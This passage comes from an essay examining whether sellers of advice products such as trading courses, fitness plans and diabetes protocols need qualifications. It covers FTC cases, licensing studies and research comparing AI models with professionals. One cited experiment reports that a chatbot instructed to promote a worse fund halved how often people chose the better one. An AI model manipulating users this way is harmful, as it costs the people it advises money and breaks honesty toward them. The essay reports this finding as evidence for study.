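Raging Bull, a New Hampshire company, sold something close to request B on a much larger scale. Subscribers got lessons, along with real-time alerts when an instructor bought or sold a share or option. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) alleged that the company had defrauded consumers of more than $197 million in three years. On one page, the company offered to show visitors how to "DOUBLE or TRIPLE your account in One Week!"

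The founders, Jeff Bishop and Jason Bond, presented themselves as traders who had made millions. According to the FTC, both men had "substantial and persistent losses" from their own trading and lived mainly on subscription fees. Bond, a former gym teacher, boasted in a 2020 email of huge gains in 2015 and 2016 and added that "2018 is no different". He later told the state's securities regulator that he had lost money in 2018. The advertisements also showed him speaking at Harvard Business School, but the school had never invited him and the company had paid for the event.

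Another instructor, Kyle Dennis, compared one of his strategies to a double-or-nothing casino bet with odds of "95/5". Those odds predict 19 wins and one loss in 20 bets. Someone who started with $1,000 and bet half the account each week would then have about $1.1 million after 20 weeks, so the claim was unlikely to be true. An AI assistant asked to put the claim on a sales page could do this calculation in a second. Dennis admitted under oath that he didn't track his subscribers' results, though he had made more than $13.6 million from selling to them.

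The FTC sued Raging Bull under laws on deception and online subscriptions, neither of which requires stock pickers to be qualified. Raging Bull settled in 2022 for about $2.4 million and claimed "total vindication", according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *N.H. stock tip firm settles with FTC, declares 'total vindication'* (2022). The FTC says Dennis later accepted a permanent injunction against false earnings claims.

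The $197 million appears to be what subscribers paid the company, since the FTC worked from the company's account statements. That would not include what subscribers lost by copying the trades. The FTC said some had lost tens of thousands of dollars on just a few trades, but it gave no total for these losses.

### What happened to the students

The evidence is better for students of Online Trading Academy, a Californian company that charged up to $50,000 for courses and took in more than $370 million. It told people that its "patented strategy" could make money whether markets rose or fell. Students could borrow the fees at 18 per cent interest, and the FTC alleged that salespeople led some to expect trading profits would soon repay the loan.

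In 2018 the company asked its customers whether they were making money. Of those who answered, 3 per cent said they were making "a lot", 31 per cent said "a little" and 66 per cent said they were making none. The chief executive reportedly forbade anyone to take a copy of the results out of the room. Data from a trading platform the company recommended showed that many students never traded, and that nearly 75 per cent of those who traded lost money.

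These figures have no comparison group. Most amateurs who make frequent trades do badly, so the students might have lost as much without the course. But the figures are damning for a company that promised profits in any market, and the company had them while it was still advertising.

The academy also told buyers that its instructors were active, successful traders. The FTC called those claims false or unsubstantiated and said several prominent pitchmen had admitted they didn't make significant money from trading. The 2020 settlement included a $362 million judgment, but the company and its executives couldn't pay most of it. They agreed to pay between $5 million and $9.1 million, hand over vehicles and offer to forgive students' debts. The FTC eventually sent $5.4 million to 31,144 buyers, an average of about $173 each.

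Some students thought the teaching was poor. A man who commented under the FTC's announcement described an instructor who recommended an options trade shortly before a company's earnings report. The trade would lose value if traders came to expect bigger price swings, as they usually had before that company's reports. If the man's account is right, the instructor gave bad advice and should have known better. The FTC didn't need to show that the teaching was poor, because its case concerned the company's promises and the contracts that kept customers quiet.

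IM Mastery Academy, later called IYOVIA, charged up to $400 a month for training in trading and also paid customers to recruit others. It took in more than $1.2 billion from 2018 onwards, much of it from young people who saw its salespeople posing with cars and watches. The FTC and the state of Nevada sued in 2025, alleging that its "educators" were often salespeople with no formal training, credentials or trading records. The company did not track whether customers succeeded, but its own data showed that 60 per cent stopped paying within a month and 90 per cent within six months.

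*IM Mastery Academy 'Ringleaders' Settle Government Charges* (2026), by the American consumer group Truth in Advertising, lists ten counts in the lawsuit against the company, which sold trading courses. The counts concern false earnings claims, telemarketing and subscriptions, and half of them repeat the federal charges under Nevada law. None is for using unqualified teachers, although the FTC used the teachers' lack of credentials as evidence that the claims were baseless. In a 2021 group chat, the chief executive, Christopher Terry, predicted fines of $20 million to $30 million if the FTC investigated. In May 2026 he, his wife and three companies accepted a $795.8 million judgment and a ban on selling trading courses, and agreed to surrender assets worth nearly $90 million, according to the FTC.

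### Courses on how to sell

Lurn, a Maryland company, sold courses on starting an online business. One, "Kindle Cashflow University", taught buyers to find popular e-books on Amazon and create near-copies of them. Lurn told customers of another programme that they could earn $11,453 a month even if 98 per cent of their attempts failed. Telemarketers then offered coaching for as much as $10,000. Their script had them ask how much the customer wanted to earn and reply to any figure, "I'm 100% confident we can help you." The FTC alleged in 2023 that very few buyers, if any, had made money. Lurn and its chief executive agreed to pay $2.5 million.

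Publishing.com taught customers to sell AI-written books. Its main course usually cost $1,995, and a $9,800 add-on included coaching and software that generates outlines and manuscripts. The FTC's *In the Matter of Publishing.com, LLC*, issued in July 2026, quotes emails promising $1,000 to $3,000 a month for an hour's work a day. Many buyers made no profit. One reported spending over $49,000 on advertising, a cost the sales material had not properly disclosed.

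The FTC brought three charges against Publishing.com. The first was that its earnings claims were false or had no evidence behind them. The second concerned its "no questions asked" refund. For a time, buyers who missed a three-day deadline had to publish a book of at least 25,000 words or a two-hour audiobook to get their money back, and staff told some customers they would first have to hand over 5 per cent of their book revenue. The third was that some of the happy customers in the company's videos were employees or people connected to them. The company also held a testimonial contest with a $10,000 grand prize and sometimes made refunds conditional on a good testimonial. The FTC announced that Publishing.com and its founders had agreed to pay $1.5 million.

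None of the charges concerns the quality of the course or the books students produced with it. No one who bought one of those books and followed bad advice in it appears in the case.

| Business | Highest price | Money taken in | Money paid or assets surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raging Bull | Thousands of dollars | More than $197 million in three years | About $2.4 million |
| Online Trading Academy | $50,000 | More than $370 million | $5 million to $9.1 million, plus vehicles and debt forgiveness |
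| Lurn | $10,000 for coaching | Tens of millions | $2.5 million |
| IM Mastery Academy | $400 a month | More than $1.2 billion | More than $100 million expected |
| Publishing.com | $9,800 for the add-on | Not published | $1.5 million |

The authorities expect to recover only about 8 per cent of the money from IM Mastery, and that is the best of these recoveries. At Raging Bull the share was a little over 1 per cent. Such low recoveries weaken the argument that an assistant can help unqualified sellers freely and leave the courts to compensate buyers, at least when a seller has already spent the money.

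### The rules on earnings claims

American law allows a seller to say how much customers earn only if the seller has evidence before making the claim. According to Melton (2026), in *FTC Charges Publishing.com With False Earnings Claims*, the FTC's position is that the seller must have a reasonable basis for the figure and that the figure must reflect what a typical purchaser can expect.

The second part covers claims that are literally true but misleading. Suppose 100 people take the trader's $499 course. Three make $10,000 each and the other 97 make nothing. The average gain is $300, so students lose an average of $199 after paying the fee, and most lose the full $499. A video of one of the three winners could be accurate about that person and still mislead viewers about how students usually do.

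A seller who hasn't kept records can't meet either requirement. Raging Bull admitted in fine print that it didn't track whether its customers made money, and the FTC treated this as proof that the company had no basis for its promises. The trader in request B also has no record of students' results before the first student enrols. An assistant should leave earnings figures off the sales page until there are results to report.

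In January 2025 the FTC proposed extending its *Business Opportunity Rule* to coaching and investment programmes. The proposal would require these sellers to keep evidence for their claims. Deceptive earnings claims are already illegal, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz pointed out, but the change would let the FTC seek civil penalties for them. Both this proposal and a separate one on earnings claims were still on the FTC's list of current rulemakings for 2026.

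### Fitness plans that weren't personal

The best-known fitness case involves Brittany Dawn Davis, a Texas influencer who sold online diet and workout packages for $92 to $300 and advertised individual coaching with regular check-ins. Thousands of people bought packages, and many complained that they got much the same plan as everyone else and little or no coaching.

Texas sued Davis in 2022 under its deceptive trade practices law. One allegation was that she led people with eating disorders to believe she had special training to help them. This is the most worrying part of the case because a standard weight-loss plan can seriously harm someone who already eats too little. But the state did not have to prove that any plan had made anyone ill. In 2023 Davis agreed to pay $400,000, including $100,000 for customers.

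The lifter in request A could legally sell one plan to everybody, as long as he says so. Davis got into trouble because she promised that the plan was personal. With an AI assistant, a seller in her position could now send every customer a different plan within seconds. The promise of an individual plan might then be technically true, but buyers would probably still assume that a person had looked at their answers, and a buyer with an eating disorder would need a person to do that.

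### Cures, recoveries and deaths

"The Doctor's Guide to Reversing Diabetes in 28 Days" is the closest match in the legal record to request C. Companies linked to Agora, a large American newsletter publisher, sold it to older people for as much as $249. The FTC sued in 2019, saying the companies had falsely advertised a scientifically proven cure for type 2 diabetes that required no change in diet or exercise, while the guide blamed the disease partly on electromagnetic radiation from devices such as phones. The companies settled in 2021 for about $2 million, in a deal that also covered a misleading promotion for a book about income from "Congressional" cheques.

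Richard Gerhauser, the doctor in the title, held a medical licence, put his name to the protocol and was a defendant in the case. A rule that required only a named doctor would have allowed the guide. Under the stricter view described earlier, the expert must be qualified in the particular subject. That might have excluded Gerhauser, but a publisher that can choose its own expert will look for one who agrees with it.

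Belle Gibson, a young Australian with no professional title, falsely claimed that she had terminal brain cancer and was healing herself with food. She sold a recipe app for A$3.79 and a cookbook for A$35, and took in about A$420,000. The state of Victoria took her to court for misleading consumers, and in 2017 a federal judge fined her A$410,000. The largest part of the fine concerned money she had promised to the family of a boy with a brain tumour but never gave them.

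The judge did not need to decide whether the recipes were any good. Most were probably harmless as food, but the danger was that someone with cancer would choose them over chemotherapy. A version of request C with a true account of the seller's recovery avoids Gibson's offence but keeps some of that danger, since readers may still copy what worked for one person.

The advice itself seems to have been the problem with the Free Birth Society, an American business that encourages women to give birth without a midwife or doctor. Its leaders, Emilee Saldaya and Yolande Norris-Clark, are former doulas, who support women in labour but have no medical qualifications. They charged $399 for a video guide and $6,000 for a school for birth attendants. In November 2025 the Guardian estimated that the business had made more than $13 million since 2018. The newspaper identified 48 cases of stillbirth, newborn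 death or other serious harm involving mothers or attendants who appeared to have links to the society. In 18 of them, it found evidence that the society had significantly influenced the mothers' or attendants' decisions.

Those numbers don't give a death rate, because nobody knows how many of the society's followers gave birth safely, and some babies die in hospital too. But the Guardian interviewed families and looked at what each mother had read and heard before she decided against calling for help. This is stronger evidence linking the advice to the injury than anything in the finance cases. Most of the society's customers knew that its founders weren't doctors. Some were attracted by that, so a notice about missing qualifications would have done little to help them.

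Danielle Carr-Gomm, a 71-year-old with type 1 diabetes, died in 2016 after she stopped taking insulin at a workshop in Wiltshire, England. Its leader, Hongchi Xiao, taught a therapy of slapping and stretching the body. He congratulated her when she said she had stopped taking insulin, and he didn't call for medical help as she became gravely ill. A jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Xiao was in the room with her, whereas someone who sold her a written protocol would never have learned that she was ill.

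### Books and doctors made with AI

There is much more evidence that AI-made advice is dangerous than that it has injured people. In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned people about foraging guides on Amazon that appeared to be AI-written. The Guardian had samples from several of them checked, and an experienced forager objected that they treated smell and taste as ways to identify mushrooms. Someone who tastes a death cap to identify it may need a liver transplant. Amazon removed the books the newspaper had asked about.

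A year later, a Reddit user wrote that a whole family had gone to hospital after relying on such a book. The story spread widely and could well be true, but it is weak evidence because the writer was anonymous and no one has confirmed it.

Similarly, a reader of the herbal books mentioned earlier who treats an infection with a tincture may delay seeing a doctor by days. The company that counted the books didn't follow any readers, so its count doesn't show whether this happened.

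Richard Wordsworth was upset by a guide to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that he bought on Amazon after being diagnosed as an adult. He told the Guardian in 2025 that it misquoted people, described his condition as catastrophic and warned him that friends and family wouldn't forgive the emotional damage he caused. AI-detection software classified samples from eight such ADHD books as AI-written. Buyers get over this sort of harm, and most would never report it.

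Fake doctors have mostly sold supplements rather than guides, but they show how invented authority can be used to promote health products. In December 2025 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, described hundreds of videos that used AI to alter footage of real health experts. Some showed David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of child health in Liverpool, talking about menopause and sending women to a supplement shop. The shop denied any involvement in the videos. A year earlier the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne had warned of faked videos in which its experts promoted a diabetes supplement and disparaged metformin, a standard drug for the disease.

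Viewers who believed the second set of videos might have stopped a treatment that worked, though no one knows how many did. Those who bought the pills definitely lost money, and the real doctors lost time trying to get the videos taken down.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table breaks down what went wrong in each case. Its last column lists documented harm and excludes harm that reviewers only feared.

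| Case | Seller's qualifications | False claims | Bad advice | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raging Bull | Founders allegedly lost money trading | Central | Many buyers lost money on alerts | Fees and trading losses |
| Online Trading Academy | Instructors' success unproven | Central | Possible | Fees, debts and trading losses |
| IM Mastery Academy | Often none | Central | Not tested | Fees |
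| Lurn | Not at issue | Central | Taught buyers to imitate books | Fees |
| Publishing.com | Not at issue | Central | Not tested | Fees and advertising costs |
| Brittany Dawn Davis | Allegedly implied training she lacked | Central | Generic plans, risky for some buyers | Fees |
| Agora's diabetes guide | Licensed doctor | Central | Yes, on the FTC's account | Fees |
| Belle Gibson | None | Central | Not tested | Fees |
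| Free Birth Society | No medical qualifications | Secondary | Central | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Hongchi Xiao | No medical qualifications | Secondary | Central | A death |
| AI foraging books | Authors often untraceable | Invented authors | Yes, according to a forager | None confirmed |
| Faked doctors | Real people, faked words | Central | Dangerous if viewers stop a drug | Spending on pills |

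Consumer-protection authorities based all eight of their cases on false or misleading claims. The consultancy Analysis Group, in a wider review of the FTC's recent work, also found that earnings claims were a recurring theme. Regulators therefore seem to care about lies rather than credentials.

The conclusion is only partly right, because the FTC has no power to punish someone for lacking a credential. Congress gave it authority over unfair and deceptive practices, so its cases are bound to be about deception. Other bodies enforce licences, such as the financial regulators and dietetics boards whose cases appeared in the previous section. In 2018, IM Mastery settled with one of these regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, over allegations that it had acted as an unregistered trading adviser, according to Truth in Advertising. IM Mastery took in most of the $1.2 billion after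 that settlement.

Credentials also matter in the deception cases, but as evidence. A former gym teacher could legally teach trading, but it was deceptive to call him a stock-market millionaire while he was losing money on his own trades. In a consumer alert about IM Mastery, the FTC (2026) highlighted "educators" who often had no legitimate credentials, since buyers had paid partly for their supposed expertise. The agency would have no case on that point against a trader who admitted to having one year's experience and slightly trailing the index, though few people would pay $499 to learn from him.

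The two cases with deaths look different from the rest because honest sales pages would not have removed the danger, although false claims played some part. In both, the person giving the advice failed to recognise a medical emergency or treated it as normal. This supports the middle view's condition that the content must be sound. It also suggests that for request C, the protocol's instructions for people on insulin matter much more than an honest biography.

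### Why deception fills the files

Investigators can prove deception from documents by comparing a company's advertisement with its bank records and surveys. A mismatch between them is the offence, so the FTC doesn't need to find out what happened to any particular student.

Proving that bad advice caused an injury is much harder. Suppose 1,000 people on insulin follow a protocol, and 20 of them would have had a serious episode of low blood sugar that year anyway. The protocol raises the number to 30, so it has hurt ten people, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 30 has a one in three chance of having been hurt by the protocol. Civil courts usually ask whether the seller more likely than not caused the injury, so on these figures alone all 30 would lose. The protocol would have to more than double the ordinary risk before a typical victim could win on statistics alone.

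Many buyers never find out that the advice was bad, which is one objection to relying on lawsuits. Those who do find out may have lost only $29, too little for a lawyer to take the case. Embarrassment also keeps people quiet, especially those who told their families that the course would pay for itself.

Sellers can also suppress complaints or reward praise. According to the FTC, Online Trading Academy often made customers sign a contract before giving them a refund, forbidding them to say anything negative about the company to anyone, including law enforcement. Publishing.com offered free coaching for five-star reviews. A researcher relying on public reviews would have overrated both businesses.

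Regulators also choose large targets. A lawsuit takes years of staff time, which makes sense against a company with $370 million in sales but not against a hobbyist who took in $1,160 from forty copies. The hobbyist may be more honest than Raging Bull or may give worse advice, but wouldn't appear in the FTC's files either way. Journalists prefer striking cases, such as the fake monk.

Sellers of advice have often taken large sums by lying about results, and a few have contributed to deaths by giving dangerous health advice. We can't tell from these cases whether unqualified sellers in general harm more buyers than qualified ones do, or how much of the harm an assistant would prevent by insisting on an honest sales page.

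### Data that would settle it

Researchers could buy 300 guides at random from an online marketplace and ask specialists to mark the errors without knowing who wrote each guide. The researchers would record each author's credentials, the claims on the sales page and, if the seller would say, how much of the text an AI assistant wrote. The study would cost far less than one FTC lawsuit and would show whether dangerous errors are associated with missing qualifications, false claims or neither.

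Harm to buyers is harder to measure. The earlier strength programme example used invented injury rates of 1 in 2,000 buyers with a plain draft and 1 in 4,000 with health questions and warnings. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 94,000 buyers in each group, based on the formula 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. No one will run such a trial for a $29 guide, so researchers would have to count more common outcomes, such as sore backs and abandoned plans, or persuade a marketplace to survey its customers.

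Trade calls are easier to evaluate because every message has a time on it and every share has a price. As the earlier calculation showed, we can learn almost nothing about one trader's skill from one year of results. But if the results of 100 traders vary independently around the market's return, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their average is only 1.5 points. A year of messages from 100 paid groups would therefore give a good idea of whether members tend to beat an index fund after trading costs. The sample would have to include groups that closed during the year, because those probably lost the most.

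For request C, hospitals could ask every diabetic patient who arrives with dangerously low blood sugar whether they recently changed their diet and, if so, where they got the plan. Doctors already ask these patients what they have eaten and which medicines they take. To calculate the rate among buyers, researchers would also need sales figures, which sellers and marketplaces have.

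## Whether qualified authors give better advice

Asking a seller to find a qualified reviewer makes sense only if qualified people catch mistakes that an amateur with an assistant would miss. Researchers don't seem to have tested this on guides for sale, but they have studied whether licences improve people's work, how AI models compare with professionals, and what happens when laypeople rely on those models.

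### Stricter licences and better work

The largest study, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020), analysed more than a million requests on an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. Tradespeople could upload a licence, and the site showed a badge once it had verified the document, typically about six days later. Because the length of the wait was close to random, the researchers could isolate the badge's effect. Customers were no more likely to hire someone after the badge appeared, but they were more likely to hire someone who had just received a first review.

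Customers may ignore badges because they assume everyone has a licence, so the researchers also compared states with strict and lax rules across 18 occupations. Oregon's rules for pest control are about average, with two exams and a $206 fee. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers are one standard deviation stricter, and also require five years' experience and cost $737. Rules stricter by that amount were associated with prices about 3 per cent higher, but with no detectable change in how many customers left five-star reviews or used the site again.

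Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found something similar in dentistry, using dental examinations of new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more. Farronato and colleagues list studies of electricians, accountants and doctors that also found no benefit, or even a loss of quality. Teachers are a partial exception, but the gains were mainly in high-income areas.

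Most of this research compares strict licensing with lax licensing, so it provides little evidence about how a licensed plumber compares with someone who has no training. Kleiner and Evan Soltas came closer to that comparison by studying occupations that only some states license. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers by about 12 per cent. But customers valued the licensed work enough to offset about 80 per cent of the higher prices, so licensing may have improved quality.

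### Why medicine may be different

Customers can judge a painter's work by looking at it, but as Farronato and colleagues point out, they may not find out for years that a roofer ignored basic safety measures. The study's data, which covered about 122,500 completed hires, could also miss rare but serious mistakes. Suppose that one job in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong under lax rules and that strict rules halve the risk. If half the hires came under each set of rules, there would be about six disasters under the lax rules and three under the strict ones. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance or to change the average review.

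Such mistakes matter more in health care. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied deaths among mothers in the early twentieth century, when American states and cities began to license midwives at different times. They found that requiring a licence reduced these deaths by 6 to 7 per cent. The study compares licensing with no licensing, so it is more relevant to request C than the research on plumbers. But a midwife in 1920 attended the birth herself and had no AI model to consult, so we can't use the figure to estimate how much a licence would improve a written guide today.

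A licence also protects patients less if nobody enforces its standards. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of licensing board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School. She found that one board was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed practice than on one about quality or safety, according to a review quoted in Marginal Revolution's post *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She also found that boards had ignored or forgiven egregious misconduct by doctors and nurses.

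Allensworth's research focused on Tennessee, so boards elsewhere may do better. If they don't, a doctor who carelessly approves a bad diabetes guide has less to fear from a licensing board than the stricter view assumes. Allensworth still accepts that licensing makes sense for dangerous work that requires professional judgement, such as medicine, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Licensing Racket*. By that test, a licence matters for the coaching in request C but hardly at all for a beginner strength plan.

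### Stock tips from influencers and advisers

*Finfluencers* (2023), by Ali Kakhbod and colleagues, examined more than 29,000 people who posted tips on StockTwits, a social network for investors. About 28 per cent were skilled, and their tips returned 2.6 per cent a month more than the market's movements would explain. Another 56 per cent did worse than chance, and their tips returned 2.3 per cent a month less than the market's movements would explain. The rest did neither better nor worse than chance.

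Someone who picked one of these influencers at random and followed their tips would have earned about 0.6 per cent a month less than the benchmark. Real followers probably did worse, because the influencers with the worst tips had more followers than the skilled ones. This is evidence against the idea that buyers will find the good traders for themselves.

Qualified advisers aren't necessarily better at picking investments. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero studied thousands of Canadian financial advisers and found that they traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, for clients and for themselves. After costs, the advisers' own investments trailed the benchmark by about 3 per cent a year. They kept investing this way after leaving the profession, so they seem to have believed in their advice.

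The trader in request B therefore can't fix the trade calls just by hiring an adviser to approve them. An adviser might still improve the lessons or help a client with taxes and debts, but these studies didn't measure either benefit.

### AI and personal trainers

AI models already answer common fitness questions at least as well as certified trainers. *ChatGPT Outperforms Personal Trainers in Answering Common Exercise Training Questions* (D'hoe, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) took nine questions that trainers often hear from clients and compared a trainer's answer to each with ChatGPT's. The 27 graders, who didn't know that AI was involved, marked the answers out of 10 for scientific correctness, clarity and usefulness. ChatGPT scored higher overall on six questions, and the trainers didn't win any. The widest gap was on losing abdominal fat, where ChatGPT scored 7.96 and the trainer 5.49.

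The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old, so a current assistant would probably do better. But nine trainers is a small sample, and ChatGPT's answers averaged 241 words against the trainers' 140, so the graders may have rewarded length. A good answer to one of the questions, how to train around pain, depends heavily on who is asking. The graders found ChatGPT's answer to it clearer and more useful than the trainer's, but no more scientifically correct.

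Writing a whole training programme is harder. The systematic review *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* covers ten studies of AI-generated programmes. Experts sometimes found the programmes comparable to human ones but often had to revise them. Common weaknesses included poor health screening and too little difference between plans for strength and muscle growth. In three studies, people who followed AI programmes became fitter, but beginners tend to improve on almost any sensible plan.

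*Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?* (Zucker, 2026) describes two studies with more favourable results. In a 2025 case study in BMC Public Health, programmes written by GPT-4 were judged to be as safe and effective as those of human coaches, though a case study can't show how often that holds. In the other study, 216 people followed a 16-week programme through an app that monitored their movements with a phone camera. Their results were similar to those from a programme led by a human trainer. But the participants were mostly young, healthy men, certified professionals ran the study, and a PDF can't monitor a user's movements as the app did.

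### AI and doctors

In medicine, one of the most impressive results of 2026 comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in the journal Science. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what to look for in the physical examination, then chooses tests and updates its diagnosis as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

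Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system diagnosed 83 per cent of them correctly, compared with 22 per cent for doctors working without references and 36 per cent for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, according to Park (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors scored 47 per cent.

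The doctors were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The test was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients. Even so, a medical licence alone doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis than an AI system's.

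### AI and money

The evidence is weaker for finance. Saturn, a financial technology firm, found that AI models answered financial questions wrongly 57 per cent of the time on average (*AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, Professional Adviser, 2026). Saturn has a commercial interest in the result, and the figure means little without human advisers' error rate on the same questions.

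Independent researchers at the University of Georgia found that chatbots gave inconsistent financial advice (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). Experts interviewed by Bisaha thought AI could get the fundamentals right but might struggle with nuanced questions (2026, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*). If they are right, an assistant is fairly well suited to helping with the trader's lessons on costs and diversification, but less suited to answering a member's question about their own savings.

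An assistant's knowledge also helps buyers little if the person instructing it wants to sell them something worse. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse one, the share of people who chose the better fund fell from 64 to 34 per cent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

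The trader in request B is in a similar position to the bank. An assistant that writes whatever persuades people to join could do more damage than one that knows too little. The result also casts doubt on how much the middle view can rest on disclosure, at least when the advice itself is slanted.

### Plans for people nobody has assessed

A test question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but someone who writes a guide for sale doesn't have those facts about the buyers. This limits professionals as well as amateurs. The systematic review of training programmes found that AI models wrote substantially better plans when they had more detail about the person. The lifter can write a plan for a typical beginner, but he can't adapt it to a buyer's bad knee if he doesn't know about it.

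Doctors get many of these facts by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO's success also depends on asking questions and ordering tests. If the seller in request C prints a model's advice as a protocol, the model can't question the buyers or order tests for them.

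AI models can still make mistakes when patients describe their own problems. The same paper reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the emergencies, the service suggested an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if friends or relatives played down the symptoms.

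Part of the problem may be how researchers test these models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the right level of urgency 63.6 per cent of the time in an exam format and 70.1 per cent when they received messages like those a patient would write. Even with the patient-style messages, about three in ten answers were wrong. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

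### What laypeople do with a good answer

People can get bad results from a model that can give the right answer. In Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned some to use one of three AI models and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

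When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The AI users chose the right course of action no more often than that group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of conversations, down from 95 per cent when they saw the whole scenario. Users often left out important symptoms, and the opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. That 69 per cent fell by at least another 34 percentage points because users didn't include the right condition in their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these suggestions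 were correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing between them.

A seller could lose information in the same two ways. A diabetes coach who doesn't know that insulin matters won't mention it in the prompt, and may cut the warning about it from the draft to save space. But the comparison is inexact, because someone writing a guide has days rather than minutes and can paste the assistant's whole answer into the document. The study also used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether this will help their users.

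### Who notices a bad draft?

An experiment at IG, a British trading company, comes closer to a seller's situation because the participants had to produce something for publication. For *The GenAI Wall Effect* (2025), Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues asked 78 employees to plan and write an article for the company's website. Some wrote such articles as part of their job, some worked in marketing, and the others were software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group an AI tool. Executives marked the work from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average scores.

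| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, everyone could plan an article about as well as the writers. The marketing specialists could also roughly match the writers at writing one, but the developers and data scientists scored no higher on the writing with AI than without it. Many of them pasted in the tool's suggestions because they couldn't tell which to change. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter that people outside their own field are "just performing at the baseline of the model", although they may catch a blatant mistake.

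The lifter resembles the marketing specialists because he knows what a normal training week feels like, while the would-be diabetes coach is closer to the developers. But the groups were small, with only 12 writers, and the result depends on how good the tool was. If a 2026 model's unedited output is better than most professionals' work, a seller who pastes it in unchanged may do better than one who edits it.

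Fluent writing makes mistakes harder to see. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, warns that patients have few ways to tell well-written text from medically sound advice. A seller without medical training would have the same difficulty. The doctors who took part in the study complained that the AI answers gave no traceable sources and too little safety information.

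Professionals miss mistakes too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors whose work includes assessing skin conditions each answered 16 questions with help from an AI model. Their invitations didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

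*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts in a very different field, the assessment of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments. They caught large errors more often than small ones. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they rarely changed their own ratings. If a reviewer caught dangerous errors in guides at the same rate, they would catch all three errors in a guide that had three only about 9 per cent of the time.

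A better model might therefore protect buyers more than a reviewer does. If a model gets one in 200 instructions dangerously wrong on average, and the errors are independent, a guide with 200 instructions has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one dangerous error. A reviewer who catches 44 per cent of errors reduces this to 43 per cent, while a model that makes a tenth as many errors reduces it to about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that a reviewer only finds errors in the text, but a good specialist might also say that nobody should sell the protocol at all.

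### What the seller's ignorance still affects

If the assistant knows more than the seller, and on some tasks more than a licensed professional, the seller's lack of expertise matters less to the quality of the advice. It still affects what the seller asks the assistant for, which errors reach the buyer, and what happens when a buyer needs help.

An assistant can make up for poor questions by asking its own. The lifter may not think to mention that many of his followers are over sixty, but he can say so if the assistant asks who will buy the plan. This works less well for request C, because the seller may not know which medicines future buyers take.

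Missed errors should become rarer as models improve, although those that remain may be harder for an amateur to notice. The lifter can try his strength programme before selling it and would find out if a week of deadlifts was impossible to complete, but the diabetes coach can't safely test a protocol on people who take insulin.

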